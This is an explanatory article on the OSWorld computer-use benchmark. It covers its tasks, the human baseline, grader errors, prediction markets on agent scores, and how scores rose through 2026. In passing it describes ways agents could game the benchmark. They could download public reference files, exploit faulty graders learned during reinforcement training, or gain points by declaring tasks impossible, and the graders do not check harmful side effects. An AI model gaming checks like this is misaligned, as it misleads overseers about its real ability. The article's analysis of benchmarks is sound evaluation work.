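# Manifold markets on when AI agents would reach human-level scores on OSWorld

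## What OSWorld tests and where the 72% human score comes from

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the highest score an AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The main market, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, resolved to 70–80% on 17 January 2026. Computer science students had earlier completed about 72% of the original tasks, which falls in the same range.

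OSWorld tests computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by reading its screen or interface data and issuing clicks, keystrokes or code. Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *OSWorld* (2024) to address the limitations of earlier benchmarks. Some provided only recordings of people at work, so they counted only one way of doing each task as correct. Others ran live but limited the agent to a few websites or to coding. OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) running Ubuntu Linux, and a script checks the result.

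### One task from start to finish

Each task is a small text file. According to OSWorld's documentation, the file holds the instruction, the steps that prepare the machine, and the grading function with the files it needs. One such instruction reads "On page 2, add a note same to the title into the slide", and goes on to ask for the title in bold. (The awkward English is in the original.)

Before the agent starts, the test software resets the virtual machine to a saved snapshot, copies a presentation onto its desktop and opens it in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues deliberately had the agent begin in the middle of somebody's work, because people often want help partway through a job.

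Developers can give the agent a screenshot, by default 1920 by 1080 pixels, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured description of the windows, buttons and text fields on the screen, made for screen readers and similar aids. The raw tree usually has more than a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so Xie and colleagues filtered it. After filtering, about 6,000 tokens were enough for nine screens in ten. They also tried drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the agent could choose a box by number instead of working out coordinates.

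The agent replies with Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. It can move the pointer, click, drag, scroll, type and press key combinations. Three special commands let it wait, declare the task done or declare it impossible. The machine runs the code and gives the agent a new view of the screen, and this repeats until the agent stops or reaches the step limit. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps in their first experiments.

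One early agent failed the slide task. It clicked the scrollbar, then the thumbnail of the second slide, then a text box, where it typed "Team Members", selected all the text and pressed Ctrl+B. It then clicked the Bold button, which normally undoes the bolding from Ctrl+B. As far as one can tell from the commands, it never opened the speaker notes.

Grading starts when the agent stops. A script brings the Impress window to the front, presses Ctrl+S, fetches the saved file and compares it with a reference copy that already contains the right changes. For a task that involves deleting Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data, and for one that involves adding recipients to a draft email, it looks for their addresses in the accessibility tree. The benchmark has 134 such grading functions. Success earns 1 and failure 0, though some tasks allow a fraction for partial success.

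OSWorld scores only the final state. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, points out that an agent loses nothing by reaching the right state through an odd series of actions. It could even find the public dataset online and download the reference file, though Epoch knew of no case of this. Damage along the way doesn't reliably lower its score either. Xie and colleagues concede that their graders do little to check for harmful side effects, and say they found no efficient way to detect them.

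### The tasks

Nine of the authors, all computer science students, spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours building the 369 tasks. They drew on forums, tutorials, how-to sites and videos, and took 84 tasks from older benchmarks. Eight tasks need Google Drive, where network changes can break the setup. Evaluators may leave these out, according to the *OSWorld* project page, and most do, so scores usually refer to 361 tasks.

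The table covers all 369 tasks. The counts in the last column are calculated from the success rates that Xie and colleagues published for each application.

| Software | Tasks | Impossible by design | Completed by the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu itself (files, settings, terminal) | 24 | 5 | 18 (75%) |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 29 (62%) |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 | 38 (81%) |
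| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 17 (74%) |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | 36 (78%) |
| Thunderbird (e-mail) | 15 | 1 | 7 (47%) |
| VLC (video player) | 17 | 3 | 12 (71%) |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | 17 (74%) |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 | 19 (73%) |
| Several applications together | 101 | 1 | 74 (73%) |
| All | 369 | 30 | 267 (72%) |

The 101 tasks that span several applications make up 27% of the benchmark. In one, the agent must update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts.

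The 30 impossible tasks, about 8% of the total, require features that the software has dropped or never had, such as saving a logo as an SVG file from GIMP. The right answer is to declare the task impossible, so an agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 8.1%. In their first tests, where the best agent scored only 12.24%, Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up readily enough to gain points this way. The effect matters much less at higher scores, because an agent that gives up too easily loses more on the other 339 tasks than it gains on these.

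Most OSWorld tasks are short chores. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar et al., 2025) compiled human solutions to all 369, and Epoch reports from its counts that the median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands). Filling the background layer of an open image with green takes about that many. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. Marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet takes 104, which is rare. Tasks in *OSWorld2.0*, the benchmark's 2026 successor, take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and agents need an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld.

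### The students' 72%

Xie and colleagues tested computer science majors on the same tasks, choosing students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The researchers timed them on every task and recorded whether the result was correct. The students correctly completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%.

The human score apparently reflects a single attempt at each task. The paper does not say so explicitly, but the Manifold market's rule writers inferred it, so they barred agents from counting the best of several attempts.

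The median task took the students 111.94 seconds, just under two minutes, but a significant number took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues also gave people 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of website tasks, under the same conditions. There the median was 35 seconds and the success rate 88%. The OSWorld tasks were plainly harder for people, and the difficulty sat mostly in the slow ones. On tasks that took up to three minutes the students succeeded more than 80% of the time, and on longer ones just under half the time. The slow tasks, a little under a third of the benchmark, account for more than half of the 102 failures. (This is partly circular, since a task on which people flounder will also take them long.)

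The 72% score does not represent expert performance. People new to Thunderbird completed 7 of its 15 tasks, and someone who had used the program for years would very likely do better. Epoch suspects that much of the time on the longer tasks went into learning unfamiliar programs. Office workers doing the same tasks in software they use daily would be a tougher comparison, but the original paper did not include that test.

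Scores above the human 72% are possible, at least on the revised tasks, where the top agent stood at 90.2% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Faulty tasks must have caused some of the students' 102 failures. The OSWorld team was still repairing tasks during the human tests, and many faults survived until the larger repair that XLANG Lab announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The OSWorld paper doesn't break down why the students failed. Epoch assumes a mixture of unclear instructions, weak motivation and broken tasks, which seems right, but the proportions are unknown.

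The 72.36% figure is also less precise than its two decimals suggest. Without the eight Google Drive tasks, the human score would be between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how many of the eight the students had solved. A different group of students would probably have changed it by another point or two. An agent that scores 73% has matched these students, but the baseline is too imprecise to show whether it has beaten them.

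### What a score measures

Epoch's review gives reason to doubt that OSWorld scores mainly measure how well an agent can look at a screen and click its way around, which is what "computer use" suggests. One of the review's two authors went through every task and the other checked a random sample. Most of their percentages depend on how often the two agreed. They used a version later than the July 2025 revision, so the faults they list remained after that repair.

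Epoch found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where users type commands. In one, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user asks how to force it to quit from the command line. Epoch considers such tasks fair, since typing commands is part of using a computer. In a further 30%, a person would normally use menus and buttons, but an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would drag and paste, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of Python, and the grader will accept the result.

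Early agents were bad at clicking. In a sample of 550 failed runs, Xie and colleagues found misplaced clicks in more than three quarters. Agents can avoid this weakness by running code. Epoch notes that agents with tools for doing so score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those restricted to the graphical interface, and it observed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, installing Python packages for spreadsheets during a task. Similarly, Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that an agent told to trim a video with GIMP used a command-line tool instead. A rising score may therefore reflect better programming as much as better handling of a screen. That makes no difference to someone who only wants a spreadsheet filled, but it makes the overall score a poor guide for someone who wants an agent to work in a program that scripts cannot reach.

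The instructions can also be ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on each of three slides: right on the third, centered on the fourth, and left on the fifth. It is unclear whether the user wants to move the box or the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the group or its top member. One of Epoch's authors thought the task hopelessly ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that the grader required aligning the text in the top box only. Epoch found many such tasks, and in a surprising number of them, guessing the intended meaning was by far the hardest part.

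Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating software, and a capable agent can fail an ambiguous task by making a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong. Epoch could not say how many tasks are ambiguous, but suggests at most 28%, since people completed the other 72%. The share could be higher, though, because the 72% may well include ambiguous tasks on which a student guessed right.

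About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate that Epoch considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some errors fail correct work, which keeps a good agent below 100%, and others pass poor work. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but Epoch's own check gives 25.27, so an agent that calculates correctly fails. Another task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires noon on both days, although the instruction doesn't mention noon. In a third, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, and the grader passes any reduction, even to a useless 10%. Near the top of the scale, a gap of a few points between two agents may therefore depend on which one happens to match the faulty graders.

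Finally, about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend. Its grader checks for particular elements at fixed places in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. Later agents have all used the versions of these sites that were live on the day of their run, rather than the versions the students used in early 2024 or before.

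## The markets, their rules and what traders expected

On Manifold, users post questions about the future and bet on the answers with mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. New users get some mana free and can buy more, but they cannot convert it to cash, according to Manifold's FAQ. Users trade mostly for prestige and the satisfaction of being right.

A Manifold question can have several possible answers. Its creator can treat them as independent or make their probabilities add up to 100%. The second option suits a question about the best OSWorld score, since that score can fall in only one range. A trader buys shares in a range. Each share pays Ṁ1 if the range is correct and nothing if it isn't, so a price of Ṁ0.21 corresponds to a probability of 21%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain about Ṁ0.09 on each share at that price, and buying raises the price until the expected gain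 disappears. The prices can therefore serve as the traders' joint estimate, though a poor one if few people trade. The market ends with its resolution, the decision on which answer was correct, and Manifold then pays the traders.

### The main market and its rules

In the main market, traders bet on the best performance on OSWorld by 31 December 2025. The lowest range ran from 24.5%, the record at the time, to 40%, and six ten-point ranges covered scores from 40% to 100%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, attribute the record to OSCAR, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Thirty-four people traded a total of about Ṁ110,000. The most successful trader made Ṁ5,646, more than twice as much as the runner-up.

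The question came from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations. AI Digest also chose the score that would settle the market, which could be lower than the highest score anyone had announced. A score exactly on a boundary went to the higher range, so 80% would have counted as 80–90%.

AI Digest had to use judgment because a leaderboard alone could not show whether the conditions in Manifold's rules had been met. The most generous condition let developers use any method, including giving a model extra tools, putting it into an agentic framework (software that combines one or more models into a workflow) or using other techniques to improve its performance as it ran. The rules don't include a reason for this, but a person who wants a spreadsheet filled in has no reason to care whether one model or several do the work.

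However, the system could not have a systematic unfair advantage over the students who set the 72% human baseline, because the comparison would then mean little. One example in the rules is an AI system with internet access competing against people without it. That is very unlikely to have mattered here, because some OSWorld tasks require everyone to use the live web.

Under another rule, the computing power used on a task could cost no more than the wages of a person doing it equally well. The rules refer to "realistic deployment constraints", and an agent that costs more than the worker it replaces is of limited practical use. The limit could be tight. The students' median task took just under two minutes, so at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, an agent could spend about 62 cents on it. The rules don't specify a wage or whether a cheap task could offset an expensive one. Costs can also be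 hard to establish. When OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Binksmith and colleagues had to estimate how much of the score would fit within the cost limit, and they marked their 24% figure as unconfirmed.

The rules also excluded pass@k, a score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the grader. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 50% with one attempt per task, but about 94% with four independent attempts (1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375). The rule writers reasoned that the students, who apparently had only one attempt, would probably have done better with more. Binksmith and colleagues give a more practical reason for excluding pass@k on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems: engineers at work generally don't have the hidden tests that decide whether their repair is right.

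The survey did accept repeated attempts on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. For the score it accepted, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts at each problem and the scoring program picked the best. The human results for RE-Bench also included a best-of-eight score.

Finally, AI Digest could adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that training on the test had raised it substantially. OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, so a model could learn the answers to these tasks without becoming much better at using a computer. The rules don't specify what evidence would be enough or how to calculate an adjustment. They also don't cover revisions to the benchmark, and this omission mattered once OSWorld-Verified appeared in July 2025.

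### What the prices implied

Early prices survive from a version of the market that had the same rules but used Sweepcash, a separate currency that traders could exchange for cash prizes. Manifold closed this version on 12 February 2025, more than ten months before the deadline, because it was ending all its cash markets. It told investors that regulation and competition had changed. The cash prizes had been a way around American restrictions on election and sports markets.

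No correct answer was available yet, so Manifold settled the cash version at the probabilities it showed at the time. The table compares these with the main market's last prices before it resolved in January 2026.

| Best score | Cash version, 12 February 2025 | Main market, last prices |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5–40% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 40–50% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 50–60% | 11% | 2.0% |
| 60–70% | 18% | 7% |
| 70–80% | 21% | 83% |
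| 80–90% | 24% | 4% |
| 90–100% | 13% | 1.9% |

The cash prices add up to 101 because of rounding. The top three ranges account for 58 of those 101 points, so the traders put the chance of a score of 70% or more at about 57%.

Estimating the chance of beating the students requires an extra assumption, because their score of 72.36% lies inside the 70–80% range. If the probability is spread evenly within that range, 76% of it lies above the students' score, which is about 16 of the range's 21 points. Adding the 24 and 13 points from the higher ranges gives 53 out of 101, or roughly 53%. The chance would be only 37% if all of the probability in the 70–80% range lay below the students' score, and 57% if all of it lay above.

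No range began at the human baseline of 72.36%, so the market never priced "human level" directly. This problem grew worse as traders became more confident. At the last prices in the main market, the chance of beating the baseline could have been anywhere from 6% to 89%, depending on where in the 70–80% range traders expected the score to land.

The cash prices are weak evidence because only nine people traded and Manifold recorded a total of just 63.81 in Sweepcash. One trader could have produced much of the pattern.

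### The survey behind the market

The AI Digest survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, had many more participants, with 421 respondents, of whom 352 answered the OSWorld question. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was a score of 60%. Respondents saw the record of 24.5% and the human score, so the median respondent expected agents to close about three quarters of the gap within a year.

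AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter, and they were not typical of the public. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even so, the group's median forecast was well below the human baseline.

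Respondents disagreed about what limited the agents. Those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that researchers would solve with more time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required multimodal skills (making sense of a screen as well as text), which language models tended to struggle with.

The pessimists had a good case at the time, because misplaced clicks were common in early agents' failed runs. But Epoch AI considers their argument overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. Probably few people knew this when they made their forecasts.

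The median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that about 86% of the 127 valid intervals contained it, so as a group these respondents were, if anything, slightly too cautious. That figure may be based on a provisional result of 66.3%, which Epoch later corrected to 72.6%. Some prominent respondents were more optimistic about benchmarks in general. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

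### Metaculus and AI 2027

The same question ran on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probability distributions instead of buying shares. In June 2025, the combined median of only 11 forecasters was 72.3%, with half of the probability between 62.9% and 82.3%. The median was 70.8% in an earlier estimate from 10 people and 71.9% in a later one from 12. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, an undated list of the survey's questions, also gives 72%.

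A full distribution avoids the difficulty with Manifold's ranges. The June median was 72.27% before rounding, very close to the students' 72.36%, so this handful of forecasters gave agents about an even chance of matching the students.

The cash market's prices imply a median of about 74%, close to the Metaculus forecast and far above the survey's 60%. News probably explains part of the difference, because OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that scored 38% on OSWorld, just after the survey closed. The survey's respondents knew only of a much lower record, while Metaculus users could revise their forecasts as new scores came in. But the cash market had nine traders and Metaculus had about a dozen forecasters, so differences in who took part could explain as much as the news.

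A more aggressive forecast came from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, who helped run the AI Digest survey, co-wrote it. *AI 2027* forecast that agents would reach 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), and put a typical skilled non-expert at 70%. The survey's median respondent had expected agents to reach 60% by the end of the year.

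Manifold's markets on the AI 2027 scenario did not include this OSWorld score. In one market, users could bet on whether at least two of three developments predicted for 2025 would occur: agents sold as personal assistants or working autonomously inside companies, subscriptions costing more than $100 a month, and data centers for training much larger models. Another market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), had more answers and covered topics including company revenue and computing power.

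### Other bets on computer work

Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* was directly about human-level computer work but used no benchmark. It was based on a prediction by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that before 2026 large language models would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The creator planned to invite counterexamples and judge them personally. One trader suggested a task he had just finished, adding an automatic save to the column filters of a table in his company's software, and was told it would count.

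At one point Manifold showed a 14% chance of success, with 95 people trading. The market resolved to "no" on 17 January 2026, the same day the OSWorld market resolved to 70–80%. The two results are compatible because an agent can match the students on OSWorld while failing more than a quarter of the tasks, but a single convincing failure was enough to prove Ngo's prediction wrong.

In a later Manifold market, *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, traders could bet on the quarter in which the top score on the official leaderboard would reach 95%. When only two people had traded, for a total of Ṁ100, the prices were 20% for January–March, 29% for April–June, 31% for July–September and 20% for October–December.

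The market had no answer for "not in 2026". Its prices still added up to 100%, so at best they estimated when agents would reach 95% if they did so that year, not how likely that was. A trader asked what would happen if they didn't, and the page shows no reply. The background text was also out of date. It put the best systems at 84.4% of human capability, or about 61% of the tasks, and described "substantial headroom to human-level performance", but an agent had already reached 70% in October 2025.

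The 95% threshold was also demanding. Serious errors affect about 10% of the tasks, so an agent may need to satisfy some faulty graders to reach it.

By 7 August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard. This was below the required 95%, so the first two quarters, which traders had given a 49% chance, were ruled out and the other two were still open. The rules cancel the market if the benchmark is "substantially modified or discontinued". The release of *OSWorld2.0* in June 2026 does not clearly meet that condition, because the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard was still adding results in August. If no agent reaches 95% by the end of December, none of the four answers will be correct.

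## How agents' scores rose from 12% to above the human baseline

In the original study by Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 12.24% working from the accessibility tree. By February 2026 a general-purpose model had narrowly passed the students' score of 72.36%, and that July an agentic framework reached 90.2%.

The table lists leading scores and the conditions under which they were achieved. "Single" means one model operated the computer. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Max were reported by their developers and are taken from Steel.dev, a website that tracks AI benchmark results. The other OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard. A dash marks a score listed without a step limit.

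| Date | System | Version | Step limit | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | Original | 15 | Single | 12.24% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 15 | Single | 14.9% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 50 | Single | 22.0% |
| Jan 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | Original | Probably over 50 | Single | 38.1% |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | Original | – | Single | 42.9% |
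| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 50 | Single | 43.9% |
| Aug 2025 | CoAct-1 | Verified | 150 | Framework | 60.76% |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 100 | Single | 61.4% |
| Oct 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Verified | 100 | Framework, ten attempts | 69.9% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | – | Single | 66.3% |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 | Verified | 100 | Framework, ten attempts | 72.6% |
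| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | – | Single | 72.7% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Verified | – | Single | 75.0% |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3 | Verified | 100 | Single | 80.4% |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Verified | 100 | Framework | 90.2% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | Single | 86.0% |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Verified | – | Single | 86.1% |

### Claude and Operator on original OSWorld

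In October 2024 Anthropic gave an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a feature called computer use. Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels across and down the pointer has to move, and issues a click or keystroke. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model can use your computer* reports that Anthropic spent a lot of time teaching the model to count pixels, because it otherwise struggled to aim the pointer.

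Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives Claude a score of 14.9% with the standard limit of 15 steps. This was only slightly higher than GPT-4's score, but Claude worked from screenshots alone, and the next-best system in that category had scored 7.8%, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. With 50 steps and an improved prompt, Claude reached 22.0%. Its score on office tasks rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, while its score on Ubuntu's own tools fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, a loss of three tasks out of 24. Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

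OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025. Its model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that it scored 38.1% on OSWorld. The announcement gives the previous record as 22.0%, omitting OSCAR's 24.5%, the starting point of the Manifold market. Steel.dev lists 32.6% for the same model with 50 steps, so the 38.1% score probably depended on a higher step limit.

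The wording of the prompt may have helped too. In one OSWorld task that OpenAI published as a demonstration, the prompt also told the agent to copy text instead of retyping it, stay on the website that was already open, and say so explicitly if the task was infeasible. Hints also helped Operator on another task, where it found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 trials when the prompt explained which filters to check, and in 3 of 10 when it didn't.

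In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with one based on o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. The OSWorld score rose by less than five points, to 42.9%. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025), OpenAI said limitations in the automated grading hid part of the gain, which could be closer to 20 points. That would put the new Operator at about 58%.

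This kind of complaint was plausible. Two months later, XLANG Lab announced fixes to many graders that had rejected correct work, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the stored one but gave the same result. OpenAI was among the organizations that had reported faults.

The size of the claimed effect is harder to accept, because the faulty graders would have had to lower the new model's score by about 15 points more than the old one's. That is possible, since an agent that does more tasks correctly has more correct work for a grader to reject. But the repairs did little to raise the score of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI offered to developers, which got 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified with 50 steps. The official leaderboard has no entry for the o3 version of Operator, so it can't be used to check the claim.

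### Passing the human score

Frameworks led OSWorld-Verified through 2025. In July, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the best single model at 43.9%, three frameworks using o3 had already passed 50%. Single models overtook CoAct-1's August score within two months, but Agent S3, which chose among ten attempts at each task, stayed ahead of them. (AGI Inc. also announced 76.26% in October, for an agent that is not on the official leaderboard.)

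Claude Opus 4.6, at 72.7%, was the first general model in Steel.dev's list to score higher than the students who set the human baseline. Its lead was about one task out of 361, well within the uncertainty of the human score. Holo3, which H Company specialized for computer use, had a clear lead over the students at 80.4%.

Some of the rise in 2026 came from changes to the harness, the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on the official leaderboard in March. In June Anthropic reported 78.5% for the same model after changing the harness's tool for zooming in on the screen and the number of tokens allowed per turn. Pointer, a company that built a framework around Sonnet 4.6, got 81.5%.

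Claude Opus 4.5 gained about as much. Anthropic reported 66.3% when it released the model in November 2025, but a framework called VLAA-GUI reached 76.3% with it in April 2026, without choosing among several attempts. So a model that could beat the students' score existed before the Manifold market's deadline, but the framework it used to do so came later.

The highest published scores have since risen more slowly. At the end of October 2026, the highest single-model score in Steel.dev's list was still the 86.1% that Alibaba had reported for Qwen3.8-Max in August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model anyone can download, scored 82.0% in September. The list is incomplete and omits, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% according to R&D World (2026). It also omits Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, whose developers have published results on OSWorld 2.0. The older benchmark can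 measure little further progress anyway, because some of its tasks are faulty.

### What produced the gains

Training made a large difference even when the underlying model stayed the same. Plain GPT-4o scored about 5%, according to XLANG Lab, while the GPT-4o-based model that OpenAI had trained to use computers scored 31.3%.

Some models are trained on recordings of people using computers. They learn to predict the person's next click or keystroke from a screenshot. XLANG Lab credited such data with most of the leading models' success in July 2025. OpenCUA-32B, an open model trained this way, scored 34.8% with 100 steps, compared with 3.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it was built on.

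Reinforcement learning lets a model learn by practice instead of imitation. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Tasks like OSWorld's suit this method because a script can grade thousands of attempts without human supervision. But a model trained with a faulty grader learns to exploit the fault, and XLANG Lab found that making rewards reliable took more human work than it had imagined. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for Operator's reasoning but doesn't say in its announcement how much of the 38.1% score came from it.

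Developers could also divide the work between models. On its own, o3 scored 23.0% with 100 steps. Paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, it scored 51.0%. o3 chooses an action, such as clicking the Bold button, and Jedi supplies the coordinates. Evidently o3 had often chosen the right action but clicked in the wrong place. GTA1, another framework using o3, proposes several actions at each step and uses a model to pick the best one. It scored 53.1%.

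Higher step limits helped too, though not every agent could use the extra steps. These are official OSWorld-Verified scores:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

Most tasks are short, so agents presumably use many of the extra steps to find the right menu and undo mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with 100 steps than with 50. Higher step limits also can't explain most of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Claude's score with a 15-step limit rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to 42.9% a year later, although the first score is from the original OSWorld and the second is from OSWorld-Verified.

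### CoAct-1: writing code instead of clicking

A long series of clicks gives an agent many chances to miss. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework that could replace such a series with a script. Its Orchestrator, o3, plans the work and assigns subtasks. Its Programmer, the smaller reasoning model o4-mini, writes and runs Python or Bash code. Its GUI Operator, OpenAI's computer-use model, handles the mouse and keyboard.

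A spreadsheet task runs roughly as follows. The Orchestrator examines a screenshot and lists what the user wants. It is prompted to try the Programmer first for file operations, so it passes on the file's location and the required change. The Programmer writes a script, reads the output and corrects its code, for up to 20 rounds. Another model then summarizes the exchange for the Orchestrator. The open LibreOffice window still shows the old version, so the GUI Operator reopens the file, using up to 25 steps. Finally, the Orchestrator checks the new screenshot and either finishes or assigns another subtask.

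Song and colleagues also ran CoAct-1 without one or the other of its two workers:

| Tasks | Code only | Mouse and keyboard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Chrome, Thunderbird, VLC | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| GIMP, VS Code | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Ubuntu itself | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

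Code helped most in LibreOffice. Each worker alone completed a little over 40% of those tasks, and together they completed almost 65%, so they must have been good at different ones. Code helped little with browsing, e-mail and video. The score of 53.1% for GIMP and VS Code seems surprisingly high for an agent that can't click. Some of it may come from correctly identifying impossible tasks, since 15 of those 49 are impossible by design.

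Writing code added about ten points overall, and planning seems to have added more. The computer-use model scores about 31% alone but reached 50.7% in CoAct-1 without the Programmer, apparently because o3 was still directing it. When Song and colleagues used o4-mini for both the Orchestrator and the Programmer, the full system's score fell to 43.4%.

Searching for a setting by name did not always work. One user wanted VS Code to stop moving the cursor from the debug console back to the editor. The Programmer searched for "debug" and "console" and missed the relevant setting, whose name refers to a break in the program. In another failed task, it hid a type of folder in the current project's settings, but the grader required the change in the user's global settings.

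Some of the prompt's rules also look tailored to the benchmark. Under one of them, the Orchestrator must name new spreadsheet sheets "Sheet1", "Sheet2" and so on, which is a sensible default but also makes the result more likely to match a stored answer.

Later models needed less of this machinery. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on its own, without a separate channel for running code, though it could still open a terminal on the desktop and type commands. The agent that scored 90.2% does have a separate channel for running code.

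### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, with agents scoring above 80% on OSWorld-Verified, the benchmark's developers released a much harder successor. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks, about 70% of which would take a skilled person more than an hour.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an e-mail account, match them to bank charges and get the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new e-mail changes what it should claim. The agent is also supposed to ask the user, played by a language model, about an inconsistency in the evidence that only the user can resolve. The e-mail, banking and other web services are copies that the developers control, which avoids the problems that live websites caused in the first OSWorld.

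Scripts, with some help from a language model, run an average of about 27 checks per task. Full completion is the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every check. According to Epoch AI, the partial score is the average share of checks passed, with some checks weighted more than others. On a task with 27 equally weighted checks, an agent that passed 26 would get a partial score of 96% but no credit for full completion. Full completion is closer to the success rate on the first OSWorld, and to what a user would want from an agent handling an expense claim.

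At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. In the developers' breakdown by task length, no model completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes.

*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes most of the failures to problems other than clicking or coding. Agents forgot requirements, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of their activity.

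Opus 4.8 was also expensive, at about $72 per task. At the $20 hourly wage assumed earlier, the median task's 1.6 hours of human work would cost $32.

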